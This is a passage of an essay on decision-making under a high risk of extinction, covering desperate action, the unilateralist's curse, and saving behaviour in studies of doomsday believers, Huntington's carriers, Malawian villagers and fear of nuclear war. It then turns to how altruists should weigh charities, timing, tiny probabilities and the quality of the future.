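Other groups have ruined a resource when no rescue was needed. Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, had people draw repeatedly on a shared resource that might be destroyed if they used it too heavily. Economists predict play in such games by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern in which no player would gain by changing course alone. When the equilibrium carried a real risk of destruction, the players destroyed the resource every time, usually quickly. Some games also had a second equilibrium that was completely safe and nearly as profitable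 as possible, but the players did not settle on it.

Walker and Gardner's players had no reason to think the resource was doomed before they began. Shared resources can be lost through ordinary competition as well as despair. The players had a safe and profitable option but didn't keep to it, so self-interest may not be enough to make people protect a common chance of survival.

### Desperate action

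People who refuse to give up can also waste the remaining chance by acting desperately. In the comet example, suppose a group that needs money for research falsely announces that the comet will arrive in two years, and receives many donations. When the comet doesn't come, governments stop trusting astronomers, and the chance that governments will cooperate falls from 40 to 20 percent. The lie has then made extinction more likely, unless the donations at least doubled the chance of finding a way to deflect the comet.

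One participant in the discussion of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* described this kind of damage, in which extreme strategies "burn the coordination commons" without solving the problem. The commons here is trust between people who need to cooperate, and one group can use it up for everyone. Another participant advised against getting too clever, and thought a complicated or questionable plan was as likely to do harm as good.

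A third pointed out that a losing card player can sometimes win because the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case nearly every desperate play is worse than simply playing well. The same may be true of extinction, because much of humanity's remaining chance may come from the possibility that the danger is smaller than it looks. Suppose this possibility accounts for 1.5 points of the 2 percent chance of survival, and a last-minute rescue accounts for the other 0.5. A drastic plan triples the chance of a rescue, to 1.5 points. But it also causes a war that would destroy humanity in four-fifths of the cases where people would have been safe, which cuts the other 1.5 points to 0.3. Overall survival falls from 2 to 1.8 percent. Bold play improved the odds for the gambler described earlier because each ordinary bet was a losing one and the gambler could not win without betting,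 but humanity might survive without a drastic plan.

Violence in the name of prevention has the same weakness, and it is certain to harm its victims. Jeffrey Ladish, who proposed playing to outs, wrote in his post that most violent plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work". An attack on a company building a dangerous technology might delay one project while its competitors continue. Governments might then hide and guard the work, and treat peaceful opponents as a threat. If an international agreement accounts for 1.5 of humanity's 2 percentage points, and the attack makes that agreement a third less likely, it lowers humanity's chance of survival by half a point, or about 41 million expected lives. The delay would have to raise that chance by more than half a point to outweigh the loss, and the attackers can hardly know that it would.

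### The most optimistic group acts for everyone

Even well-meaning groups that weigh a plan carefully can do great harm if any one of them can carry it out alone. Suppose eleven groups each consider releasing a modified virus that is meant to immunise people against a deadly pandemic. The plan would in fact make extinction more likely. Each group is quite competent and has only a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the plan to be good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is

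1 − 0.9¹¹,

or about 69 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The decision belongs in practice to whichever group has the highest opinion of the plan, and that group is the one most likely to have overestimated it.

If the groups agreed to act only when a majority approved, the chance of going ahead would fall to about 3 in 10,000. A group that can't arrange a vote can still ask why nobody else has acted. If ten others had the same opportunity and information and held back, their restraint is evidence against the plan. That evidence is weaker if the others never considered the plan, or if all eleven rely on the same mistaken theory.

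Pessimism makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Suppose eleven groups agree that a plan has a 5 percent chance of saving humanity and otherwise removes any chance of survival. Ten of them put humanity's existing chance at 30 percent and would never try the plan. The eleventh puts it at 2 percent and sees the plan as an improvement. If the ten are right, the eleventh group would cut humanity's chance from 30 to 5 percent by acting, and lose about 2 billion expected lives. If the eleventh is right, it would raise the chance by 3 percentage points and save about 250 million expected lives. It should therefore act only if it is more than 89 percent sure that its estimate is the correct one.

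### When caution forfeits the chance

Letting any one group block an action can also be dangerous, by the same arithmetic. Suppose the modified virus would really save humanity, but each of the eleven groups has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. There is then a 69 percent chance that at least one will block it. A treaty that required every country to approve a mission to deflect a comet could cause extinction this way, even if every government acted in good faith. Majority voting would guard against both mistakes, but it takes time and requires voters who understand the plan.

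Bostrom's rule also favours some long shots when survival is already unlikely. If humanity has a 2 percent chance of survival and a failed plan would halve it, the plan needs only slightly more than a 1 percent chance of success. If failure would eliminate the 2 percent chance entirely, rejecting a plan with a true 4 percent chance of success would still leave the chance of survival 2 percentage points lower, a loss of about 164 million expected lives. However, it is hard to know whether a plan's chance of success is really 4 percent.

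Uncertainty can also weaken the case for restraint. Polasky and colleagues cite a study by Brozovic and Schlenker of an ecosystem with a threshold whose location is unknown. As the random shocks to the system became more variable, the best policy at first became more cautious. Once the shocks were very large, caution achieved too little to be worthwhile, and the best policy became less cautious again. Similarly, people who face a danger they can barely influence may do better to use their reserves than to save them.

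Reserves do no good unless they are eventually used. A well-kept launch site doesn't help if the comet arrives while its managers are still waiting for a better plan, and scientists who stay silent to protect their reputation for calm may speak up too late for that reputation to help. Suppose engineers could launch a deflection mission now with a 3 percent chance of success. Five years of tests would double that to 6 percent, but there is a 60 percent chance that by then the comet will be too close to deflect. Testing first would therefore leave humanity with a 2.4 percent chance, so the engineers should launch now.

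## What people do when they expect the end

People who expect the end have less reason to save, train for a career or build a factory. Economists can calculate how much a low chance of survival should reduce such investments. A few studies have looked at the actual behavior of followers of a doomsday preacher, people with a fatal gene, villagers in an AIDS epidemic and Americans afraid of nuclear war.

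### How much a sensible person would save

The community that consumed about 98 of its 100 units of supplies in the previous section was following a rule that also applies to personal saving. Suppose a person who can't affect the danger spends a share c of their wealth before it and saves the remaining share, s, for afterwards. If each doubling of spending is worth the same in either period, the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/c now and, allowing for the chance of survival, to p/s later. The two are equal when s = pc, and since c and s add up to 1,

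s = p/(1 + p).

Interest would not change the share saved. A higher return makes saving more attractive, but it also lets a smaller sum pay for the same spending later, and with this utility function the two effects cancel.

Under the rule, people always save something while p is above zero, because surviving with no money would be infinitely bad. People who fear poverty more should save more. The last column of the table assumes that the value of an extra unit of spending is inversely proportional to the square of spending, which gives s = c√p.

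| Chance of survival | Share saved under the basic rule | Share saved by someone who fears poverty more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% |
| 10% | 9% | 24% |
| 2% | 2% | 12% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% |

Even someone who expects to die in ten years needs money for those ten years. The person in the earlier example, with 40 years left and a danger 10 years away, should set aside 75 percent of their wealth for the years after the danger if survival is certain. At a 2 percent chance of survival, they should set aside about 6 percent, but the other 94 percent still has to last a decade, so a spending spree in the first year would be a mistake.

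Like the roulette puzzle, the rule assumes that the person has no heirs. Suppose a person values leaving money to their children half as much as being alive to spend it. With a 2 percent chance of living, they should save about 34 percent of their wealth if they alone are in danger, and 2 percent if everyone is. How people act when they expect their own death is therefore an uncertain guide to how they would act if they expected extinction.

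### Five dollars before Judgment Day

Harold Camping, who ran the American Christian network Family Radio, taught that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. The saved would rise to heaven, and everyone else would suffer five months of disasters until God destroyed the world on 21 October. Either way, money would be useless after 21 May. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) used this to measure how firmly Camping's followers believed him.

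The researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on Sundays 8 and 15 May. They gave each volunteer a sheet showing 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and the volunteer circled the amounts they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers then drew a ball. If the volunteer had circled its amount, they received a cheque for that sum, dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise they received $5 straight away, so nobody could gain by giving a false answer.

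The same offer went to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Judgment Day but don't claim to know when it will come. Their church grew out of the Millerite movement, which had expected the end in 1843.

The final sample was small, with 23 of Camping's followers and 29 Adventists. The median Adventist would wait four weeks for $7. Of Camping's followers, 22 turned down every amount below $500, and the other would wait for $200.

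These choices imply a minimum strength of belief. An Adventist who needs $7 in four weeks to give up $5 today values later money at 5/7 of its face value. If Camping's followers were equally patient and cared only about the average payoff, someone who needed at least $500 put the chance that the money would be of any use at no more than

5 / (500 × 5/7),

or 1.4 percent. They were therefore at least 98.6 percent sure that the world was about to end. Even the follower who would have taken $200 was about 96.5 percent sure.

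The followers chose in private, so they were not just performing for one another. For some volunteers, Augenblick and colleagues let a single coin toss decide whether the choice would count, while for others it counted only if four tosses all came up heads. The researchers thought some who had doubts might give up their belief if it was likely to cost them money, but the followers chose much the same in both conditions. With 23 people, the study could have detected only a large difference.

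About half of those approached withdrew after reading the consent form. Some refused because the offer looked like gambling or work on the Sabbath. They were probably stricter believers than those who took part, so the refusals are unlikely to explain the result. *The economics of faith* (2016), the journal version, describes the experiment as the first the researchers know of to measure religious belief with money at stake.

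This is a rare case in which the cost of a false certainty can be measured in dollars. Someone who circled every amount above $5 would have received $79 on average if the choice counted. Followers whose choice had an even chance of counting therefore gave up about $37 on average, and those who needed four heads for it to count gave up about $5. The losses outside the experiment were probably much larger. Journalists reported that believers were running down their bank accounts and closing their businesses, and several volunteers told the researchers they were making similar decisions.

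Most of Camping's followers had spent a lot of time warning others that the end was coming, and Family Radio had spent tens of millions of dollars on a campaign that included 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. But they believed some people would go to heaven. People who expect extinction have no such hope, so the experiment can't show whether they would work as hard.

On average, the Adventists put the chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetime at about 40 percent, yet their choices about money were ordinary. The two are consistent, because a person can think the end is quite likely to come in their lifetime and still have no reason to live differently this month. If that 40 percent is spread evenly over 40 years, the chance that the end comes in any particular four weeks is less than 0.1 percent.

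### What it costs to be wrong

The saving rule also shows how much people lose by saving for the wrong chance of survival. The table gives this loss as the share of wealth that someone with the correct forecast could give up and still be as well off as someone with the wrong one.

| Chance of survival that the person assumes | True chance | Loss, as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 6% |
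| 100% | 50% | 6% |
| 2% | 100% | 72% |
| 100% | 2% | 45% |

Being somewhat too gloomy or too hopeful does little harm, because it only shifts some enjoyment between now and later. But in this model, a person who rounds a 2 percent chance of survival down to zero and saves nothing faces an unlimited loss if they survive, though in practice survivors could work and earn again.

Someone torn between the two forecasts should combine them rather than act on only one. If they think it equally likely that survival is certain and that the chance of survival is 2 percent, their overall estimate is 51 percent, and they should save about 34 percent of their wealth.

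### Training for a shorter life

Few people are given a date for the end of the world, but many learn that their own life will probably be short. Huntington's disease is a fatal disorder of the nervous system that usually appears in middle age. A child of someone who has it has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who started with the same risk, some of whom turned out to have the mutation.

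People with the mutation completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1, so if a group's life expectancy fell by a fifth, its college attendance would also fall by about a fifth, for example from 50 percent to 40 percent.

Because people inherit the mutation by chance, this comparison largely avoids a problem with most studies of pessimism, where gloomy people may be poorer, sicker or less educated to begin with. But the disease may affect mood or concentration before anyone recognises it, which could explain some of the difference in education.

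Getting less education may be a good decision for a person whose life really will be short. Suppose a course costs $60,000 and raises earnings by $3,000 a year. Ignoring interest, the student needs to work for 20 years to earn the money back. A student with 40 working years ahead would come out $60,000 ahead, while one with only 15 would lose $15,000.

The same calculation works for a danger that threatens everyone. If the student will have ten years of work before the danger and, if humanity survives, thirty after it, the expected number of working years is 10 + 30p, where p is humanity's chance of survival. The course pays for itself if the student can expect more than 20 working years, which requires p to be above about 33 percent. At 90 percent the expected gain is $51,000, and at 2 percent the expected loss is about $28,000. The calculation leaves out the value a degree has, even before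 the danger, to anyone who enjoys studying.

### When treatment reached rural Malawi

People in rural Malawi had good reason to fear an early death, but they overestimated the risk. Interviewers asked them to show how likely an event was by placing up to ten beans on a plate. On average, people put their own risk of dying within five years at 39 percent. The risk for people aged 35 to 40 was 10 percent, according to official life tables. The typical respondent went to three funerals a month and knew two people who had died of AIDS in the past year.

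Free antiretroviral treatment, which slows the progress of AIDS, then became available at existing clinics. Baranov and Kohler, in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, used surveys from 2006, 2008 and 2010 to follow the same people before and after the treatment arrived. They compared changes among people living near a clinic that offered it with changes among people living further away. A few kilometres matter a lot in this region because the roads are dirt, there are few vehicles, and patients have to keep coming back for medicine.

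For someone 9 kilometres from a clinic, being about 6 kilometres closer had these effects:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Chance of reporting any savings | Up 10 percentage points |
| Spending on a child's education | Up $2.50, or about 2 percent of yearly earnings |
| Children's schooling | Up 0.3 years |
| Life expectancy implied by people's own estimates | Up 6 years |

In theory, people who expected to live longer could have saved either more or less. They had more years of old age to save for, but perhaps also more years of work. Those who had been saving for an illness or a funeral could have saved less once treatment was free. The increase in saving is therefore informative, although Baranov and Kohler counted only money and left out the land and animals in which villagers hold much of their wealth.

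HIV-negative people changed their behaviour by similar amounts. They did not need the medicine, so its effect on their own health can't explain the change, but they did have less to fear from a future infection. Neither reported earnings nor spending on clothes, seed or fertiliser rose, which suggests that people near clinics had not simply become richer. The researchers could not rule out that relief from the stress of the epidemic improved people's mental health and made them more productive. About a quarter of the 2006 sample had dropped out by 2010, though no more near the clinics than far away.

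Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that exaggerated fear of death leaves people worse off. Under the basic saving rule, a person with a 90 percent chance of survival should save 47 percent of their wealth, but will save only 38 percent if they believe the chance is 61 percent. Most of the frightened villagers were going to live, and a child who has missed school can't easily make it up later. But treatment reduced both the actual danger and the fear of it. To measure the harm done by the exaggerated fear alone, researchers would have to correct people's beliefs without changing their risks.

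Extinction also differs from what the Malawian parents feared, because it would threaten every generation at once. A mother who expects to die may still pay for her daughter's schooling, because the daughter will use it. That reason is weaker if the daughter is also likely to die young, and treatment improved the prospects of both. A person convinced that extinction is coming might cut back even more than these parents did.

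### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Nuclear war is the best-studied danger that people expected to share with almost everyone else. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that at the end of 1983, 52 percent of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50 percent. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29 percent. If some of these people meant what they said, they should have saved less.

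Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, examined whether Americans since the Second World War had saved less when the threat of nuclear war was greater. His measures of the threat included the amount of press coverage of nuclear war and the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set closer to midnight when they think disaster is nearer. After allowing for other influences on saving, he found that Americans saved substantially less when the threat was greater, but he did not regard the results as conclusive. The clock reflects the opinion of a few editors, and many other things that affect saving also changed over those decades.

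Comparing countries avoids some of these difficulties. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) used Gallup polls from 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. In the United States, an average of 54.5 percent of people thought a world war was at least as likely as not, and the private saving rate was 9.6 percent. In Greece, the figures were 18.2 and 18.9 percent. After controlling for economic growth, the age of the population, state pensions and work among older men, a country where the share of people with this view was 10 percentage points higher had, on average, a saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

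That estimate gives large countries more weight. When Slemrod counted all 20 equally, it fell to 2.2 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving out the United States made little difference. But 20 countries are very few for an analysis with six explanatory variables. He also cites Russett and Lackey, who found no consistent link across several advanced countries.

The estimate's size is another reason to doubt it. The 20 countries saved about 15 percent on average. If a tenth of the population became afraid of war and stopped saving, the national rate would fall by only about 1.5 points. For it to fall by the estimated 4.1 points, those people would also have to spend much of what they already had, or the fear would have to affect many others who thought war less likely than not. The estimate also implies that the fall in American fear between 1983 and 1989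 should have raised the American saving rate by about 9 points, roughly doubling it, but the rate did not rise by anything close to that.

Comparisons between individuals are more convincing. Using telephone surveys from April and October 1990, Russett and Slemrod found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be drawing them down. This remained true after they controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. But they could not assign fear at random, as inheritance does with the Huntington's mutation, so an anxious temperament might cause both the fear and the lower saving.

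The war didn't come, so Americans who had saved less because they feared it reached the 1990s with less money. That alone doesn't make their decision a mistake. If the chance of survival really was 50 percent, the basic rule recommends saving a third of one's wealth instead of half. Whether the danger in 1983 was anywhere near that high is still a matter of opinion. The saving studies can't settle it, because they can at most show that people saved less when they were afraid.

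### Saving when the danger is AI

The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 10 percent. Even if that covered extinction alone, the basic rule would lower the share a person should save only from 50 to 47 percent. Marcus Williams's reported estimate of 70 percent, for a world without regulation or a slowdown, would lower it to 23 percent. So a person who stops saving for retirement because of AI either is much more pessimistic than most researchers or has another reason.

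People may also save less because they expect to earn more, or to need less money, if AI goes well. Someone who is sure to survive and expects later income equal to half of their present wealth should save 25 percent of that wealth instead of 50. A 10 percent risk of extinction would justify a much smaller cut. Someone who expects AI to take their job should save more. A survey would have to ask about each of these expectations separately to show whether fear of extinction had changed how much people save.

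The same problem affects any attempt to read expectations of doom from interest rates. Slemrod suggested that fear of nuclear war might influence interest rates, asset prices and inflation as well as saving. Lenders should respond to a risk of extinction as the fishery owner does to a fixed danger, by adding it to the rate they require. Write r₀ for the interest rate lenders would accept in a safe world and λ for the yearly chance of extinction. Lenders who care about the average return then need a rate r such that

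(1 + r)(1 − λ) = 1 + r₀.

If r₀ is 2 percent above inflation, a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years raises the rate to about 3.1 percent, a 50 percent chance to 9.3 percent, and a 98 percent chance to about 51 percent. Governments of rich countries pay far less than 51 percent above inflation, so the people who lend to them can't, as a group, be acting on near-certain extinction within a decade. Camping's followers demanded far more than 51 percent, since they turned down a hundredfold return by choosing $5 now over $499 in four weeks.

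A risk of 10 percent would be much harder to detect, because it adds only about one percentage point to interest rates, and government borrowing, central banks or faster expected growth can move rates by as much. With AI, the effect of growth is a particular problem, because people who expect to be richer also want to spend more now, so lenders ask for a higher rate. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect extinction, great wealth or a mixture of the two. Low rates are more informative because they count against both expectations.

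Interest rates also depend on who can trade. Someone who is nearly sure of extinction should want to borrow as much as possible and repay as late as possible. A $10,000 loan at 5 percent, with no payments due for thirty years, grows to about $43,000. At a 2 percent chance of survival, the expected repayment is about $860, which looks like a bargain. At a 90 percent chance, it is about $39,000. But a borrower who survives owes the full $43,000 after a decade or more of not saving, and the basic saving rule places the heaviest losses in this case. Banks also rarely make such loans to private borrowers. Most pessimists can therefore do little more than stop saving, and interest rates mainly reflect the beliefs of people who have money to lend.

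## How altruists should divide money and effort

Someone who has stopped saving because the future looks short may have more money to give away. Even if they see no way to prevent extinction, they can't rank charities in the usual order, because the threat of extinction reduces some charities' impact far more than others'.

### Which present needs come first

Suppose extinction is due in five years and humanity has a 10 percent chance of survival. A charity can save a sick child who, once cured, would normally live another 60 years. As with the car crash in the opening section, only the five years before the danger are certain, so the charity adds

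5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10.5

expected years instead of 60. A clinic that relieves pain this month does as much good as ever.

The table compares four invented projects that cost the same, in years of healthy life or their equivalent.

| Project | If survival is certain | With extinction due in five years and a 10 percent chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a child with 60 years left | 60 | 10.5 |
| Improves schooling, with benefits that start after ten years | 40 | 4 |
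| Relieves the pain of many patients this year | 20 | 20 |
| Saves an adult with 10 years left | 10 | 5.5 |

Pain relief moves from third place to first, and schooling from second to last. Saving the child is now about twice as good as saving the adult, instead of six times. Saving the child is better than funding the pain clinic if humanity's chance of survival is above about 27 percent.

The date of the danger matters as much as the odds of surviving it. If the danger were 30 years away, saving the child would add 33 expected years even at a 10 percent chance of survival, again more than the clinic. For a donor who thinks 5 years and 30 years equally likely, the average of 10.5 and 33 is about 22 expected years, so saving the child is still slightly better. A donor therefore needs to be fairly sure that the end is both likely and near before moving money away from saving young lives.

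Cash gifts fall somewhere in between. Food and medicine bought this year keep their value, but a metal roof that would last twenty years loses most of its value if only five years remain. The calculation also leaves out the child's parents, who would spend those five years grieving if the child died.

Animal charities face a version of this problem even if nobody dies. Their campaigns often take years to work, and transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could make the results irrelevant before then. After about two days of work on the question, Lizka and Ben West (2025) tentatively concluded in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* that animal charities don't yet need to change radically. But they would heavily discount benefits that take ten years or more to arrive. For example, a restaurant chain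 that promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens may not keep its promise, or even exist, after AI transforms the economy.

An evaluation of a Polish animal charity assumed that such promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West sketch an alternative that lowers this to 9 years, though they call it oversimplified. They also mention a simple rule that reduces a reform's value by 10 percent for each year of waiting. Under that rule, a reform that takes ten years keeps about 35 percent of its value, and one that takes twenty years keeps about 12 percent.

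Other advocates want larger changes. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* lists several reasonable responses, including focusing more on results within five years, building the movement's capacity, and trying to make AI systems or the people who control them care more about animals. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that only two futures are plausible, and that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the world so strange that factory farming disappears. On that view, planning for farms in a world with transformative AI is wasted effort. Lizka and West also expect farming to lose out to new technology, but they don't rule out its survival through nostalgia or an unforeseen use for animals. Their doubt seems wiser than ruling out a middle course, since nobody has seen such a transition before.

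### Giving now or later

A donor who waits can invest the money and give more. Whether this helps depends on the kind of gift and on how much anyone knows about when a catastrophe would happen.

Suppose everyone knows that the danger will arrive in exactly five years and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Investments earn 5 percent a year above inflation. A donor who wants to relieve pain can wait four years and treat about 22 percent more patients. But a donor who wants to buy roofs that last ten years should give now. A roof bought today provides 5.5 expected years of shelter. In four years, the same money would buy 1.22 roofs, but each would provide only 1.9 expected years of shelter, for a total of 2.3 years.

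If the danger could come at any time, waiting is riskier. If humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving five years and the risk is the same every year, the chance of extinction is about 37 percent a year. A year's delay then cuts the expected amount of pain relief by about a third, even after interest. At a 5 percent return, waiting increases the expected relief only if the yearly risk is below about 4.8 percent.

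Some donors might prefer to keep their money until the danger has passed. After six years, $1,000 would have grown to about $1,340, but with a 10 percent chance of survival, that is worth only $134 in expectation. For waiting to be worthwhile, a dollar would have to do about seven and a half times as much good after the danger as it does today. That could happen if survivors badly needed help and had few donors. But survivors could equally be so rich, or their economy so disrupted, that the savings would be no use to them.

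Work to prevent extinction has a deadline too, and many of its costs come early. A scholarship for a new researcher does little for survival if the danger arrives before the researcher graduates. But a donor can sometimes learn what to fund by waiting a short time. Suppose engineers have two designs for deflecting a comet, only one of which will work. Each is equally likely to be the right one, and a test next year will show which it is. A donor who picks one today has a 50 percent chance of wasting the gift. Waiting for the test removes that risk, provided the four years left after it are enough to build the spacecraft.

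### One donor's share of a small chance

A gift can have little chance of mattering even when humanity has a good chance of survival, although people sometimes treat poor odds for the gift and poor odds for humanity as the same reason not to give. Suppose a billion-dollar mission would raise the chance of survival from 2 to 2.1 percent. A donor who gives $1,000 pays for a millionth of the mission, and so adds one in a billion to humanity's chance. The same gift to an equally expensive mission that raised survival from 50 to 50.1 percent would add the same amount.

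A $1,000 gift to the mission that has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving all 8.2 billion people alive today saves about 8 lives in expectation. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of a young child for about every $3,710, so $1,000 prevents about a quarter of a death. If the figures for the mission were roughly right, it would save more lives per dollar in expectation, even without counting future people.

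In practice, most gifts make no difference by themselves. A mission may need its full billion dollars before it can launch, so only the $1,000 that completes the budget determines whether the mission launches. If the donor can't tell which gift that will be, the expected effect of each gift is about the same as if it bought its own small piece of the mission.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, compares two uses of a donation. If it buys malaria nets, it has a 90 percent chance of saving ten children who would each live another 70 years, which gives an expected 630 years of life. The same money could instead lower the risk of extinction by one in a million billion. If humanity would last a billion years by avoiding extinction, with ten billion people alive at a time, this reduction is worth at least 9,000 expected years of life.

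If humanity has only a 10 percent chance of surviving an extinction threat due in five years, the malaria donation is worth about 104 years of life instead of 630, which tilts the comparison further against it. But a donor who counts only people now alive reaches the opposite conclusion. If those people have 40 years left on average, one chance in a million billion of saving all of them is worth about three hours of one person's life. The malaria nets are then better by a factor of several hundred thousand, however bad humanity's prospects are.

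Tiny probabilities are a problem mainly for donors whose reasoning relies on an enormous future. The larger the future they count, the smaller the chance of saving it can be and still outweigh everything else they might do.

### The case for following tiny chances

Wilkinson tests how far this reasoning can go with a choice he calls Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from dying of malaria, which is certain to work, or to pay for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the very distant future. If the research succeeds and the universe has the right structure, it could allow infinitely many happy lives. The chance of this might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The research still has the higher expected value, even though it would almost certainly achieve nothing and a person the donor could have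 saved would die.

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any chance, however small, can be better than a certain good if the possible gain is large enough. Wilkinson finds this view counterintuitive but argues that rejecting it is worse.

His opening argument uses a chain of choices. In a simple illustration, the chain starts with one life saved for certain. Most people would swap that for a 99 percent chance of saving ten lives. They would probably then accept a chance one-hundredth smaller to save a hundred, since each swap multiplies the number of lives by ten and lowers the chance only slightly. After 1,000 swaps the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000, and after 2,000 it is about 1 in 540 million.

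A person can respond in only three ways. They can accept the last gamble, and so accept fanaticism. They can refuse some swap along the way, which means turning down a tenfold gain to avoid losing a hundredth of the chance. Or they can say that every swap is an improvement but the last gamble is worse than the first certainty. Their preferences then form a cycle, and someone could charge them a small fee for each swap, return them to the start and do it again.

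Wilkinson also doubts that we should put much trust in intuitions about small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. But people who can't feel the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million are also unlikely to estimate a chance of one in a million billion correctly. If that estimate were a thousand times too high, Pettigrew's 9,000 years of life would fall to 9. Even a donor who accepts fanaticism in principle therefore has reason to be wary of such estimates.

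### Ignoring chances below a limit

According to Wilkinson, the philosopher Bradley Monton and several early probability theorists proposed ignoring outcomes whose probability is small enough. This would remove the case for the positronium research, but it's less clear that it would excuse a donor from helping humanity survive.

Suppose a donor ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million. Humanity has a 2 percent chance of survival, so the donor can't ignore it. Giving $1,000 to the mission raises that chance from 2 percent to 2.0000001 percent. The increase is far below one in a million, but the gift still counts in full because the rule applies to the probability of survival, not to the change in it.

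The rule's result also depends on how finely the donor divides the outcomes. Humanity might survive in a hundred million different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 5 billion. Together these make up the 2 percent chance of survival, but a donor who considers them separately would ignore every one. The donor could treat all surviving futures as a single outcome, but that hides the differences between good and bad ones.

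Applying the limit to the donor's own effect instead creates a different problem. If ten million people could each add one in ten million to humanity's chance of survival, each could reasonably call their own share negligible, but if they all ignored it, they would give up certain survival.

Wilkinson discusses another way to limit the value of a tiny chance of a vast future, which many economists favour. They put a ceiling on how good any outcome can be, so that each extra life adds less as the total grows. But this means that events far away in time can affect what someone should do today. If the ancient Egyptians lived happier lives than historians think, the world is already closer to the ceiling, and this could change whether a donor should take a gamble that has no effect on any Egyptian. Wilkinson considers that absurd. A donor who counts only people now alive avoids much of the problem,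 because only 8.2 billion people are at stake and no ceiling is needed.

### Wanting to make a difference

Many people who accept the arithmetic would still rather be sure of helping someone. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain or take a 1 percent chance of saving 200. The gamble saves two lives on average, but it has a 99 percent chance of saving nobody.

If a thousand donors each save one life for certain, they save 1,000 people. If each instead takes a separate gamble with a 1 percent chance of saving 200 people, about ten will succeed and save around 2,000, and the chance that they save fewer than 1,000 in total is only about 3 percent. When all the donors choose certainty to avoid disappointment, they save about a thousand fewer people on average.

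This caution also differs from ordinary fear of bad outcomes. The number of people who die in a year varies by far more than 200 whatever one donor does, so one more gamble hardly affects how bad the worst year could be for the world. The gamble is frightening only to a donor who wants to have personally achieved something. That wish is understandable, but it doesn't help the people the gamble might have saved.

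Preventing extinction is less comfortable than those thousand gambles, because the donors succeed or fail together. Pooling their efforts raises the chance of survival but doesn't guarantee that anyone's work succeeds. If even a perfect campaign would raise that chance only from 2 to 3 percent, all their work will most likely fail. Donors who need to see results may therefore keep going only if part of their money goes to something that works now. Giving a tenth of the budget to a pain clinic reduces the effect on survival by at most a tenth, and may preserve the rest of that effect if the donor would otherwise give up.

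### Raising the odds or improving the future

Besides trying to prevent catastrophe this century, a donor who cares about the long run can try to make the future better if humanity survives. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, calls these two aims surviving and flourishing. The value of the future is roughly the chance of survival, p, multiplied by the quality of the surviving future, F, measured as a share of the best feasible one.

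MacAskill thinks humanity's chance of survival (p) is above 80 percent and the expected value of the future if we survive (F) is below 10 percent of the best feasible future. If p is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, removing all risk would raise p by 20 percentage points, which is worth 2 percent of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would be worth 72 percent, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

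If humanity's chance of survival is p, preventing extinction can multiply the expected value of the future by at most 1/p. This limit is 1.25 when the chance is 80 percent and 100 when it is 1 percent, so someone who expects extinction has far more to gain from preventing it. Making the future better if humanity survives can multiply the expected value by at most 1/F, whatever the odds of survival, where F is the fraction of the best achievable value that a surviving humanity would otherwise reach.

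The ratio between the two prizes, MacAskill's 36, has a simple form:

p(1 − F) / ((1 − p)F).

This ratio is the odds of survival divided by F/(1 − F), the odds you get by treating quality as a probability. The table gives the ratio for different values. When it is above 1, the future loses more value to poor quality than to extinction.

| Chance of survival | Quality 50% | Quality 10% | Quality 1% | Quality 0.1% |
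|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 36 | 396 | 3,996 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 11 | 111 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The two problems are equally large when p equals F. Someone pessimistic about survival can therefore still favour work on quality, but only if they are even more pessimistic about the quality of what survives.

The size of a problem doesn't show how much one more dollar would achieve. Forethought guesses that the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, partly because ordinary people already want to survive. If each life is valued at $10 million, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percent chance that they all die. There is no similar demand for, say, fair rules about who owns other star systems.

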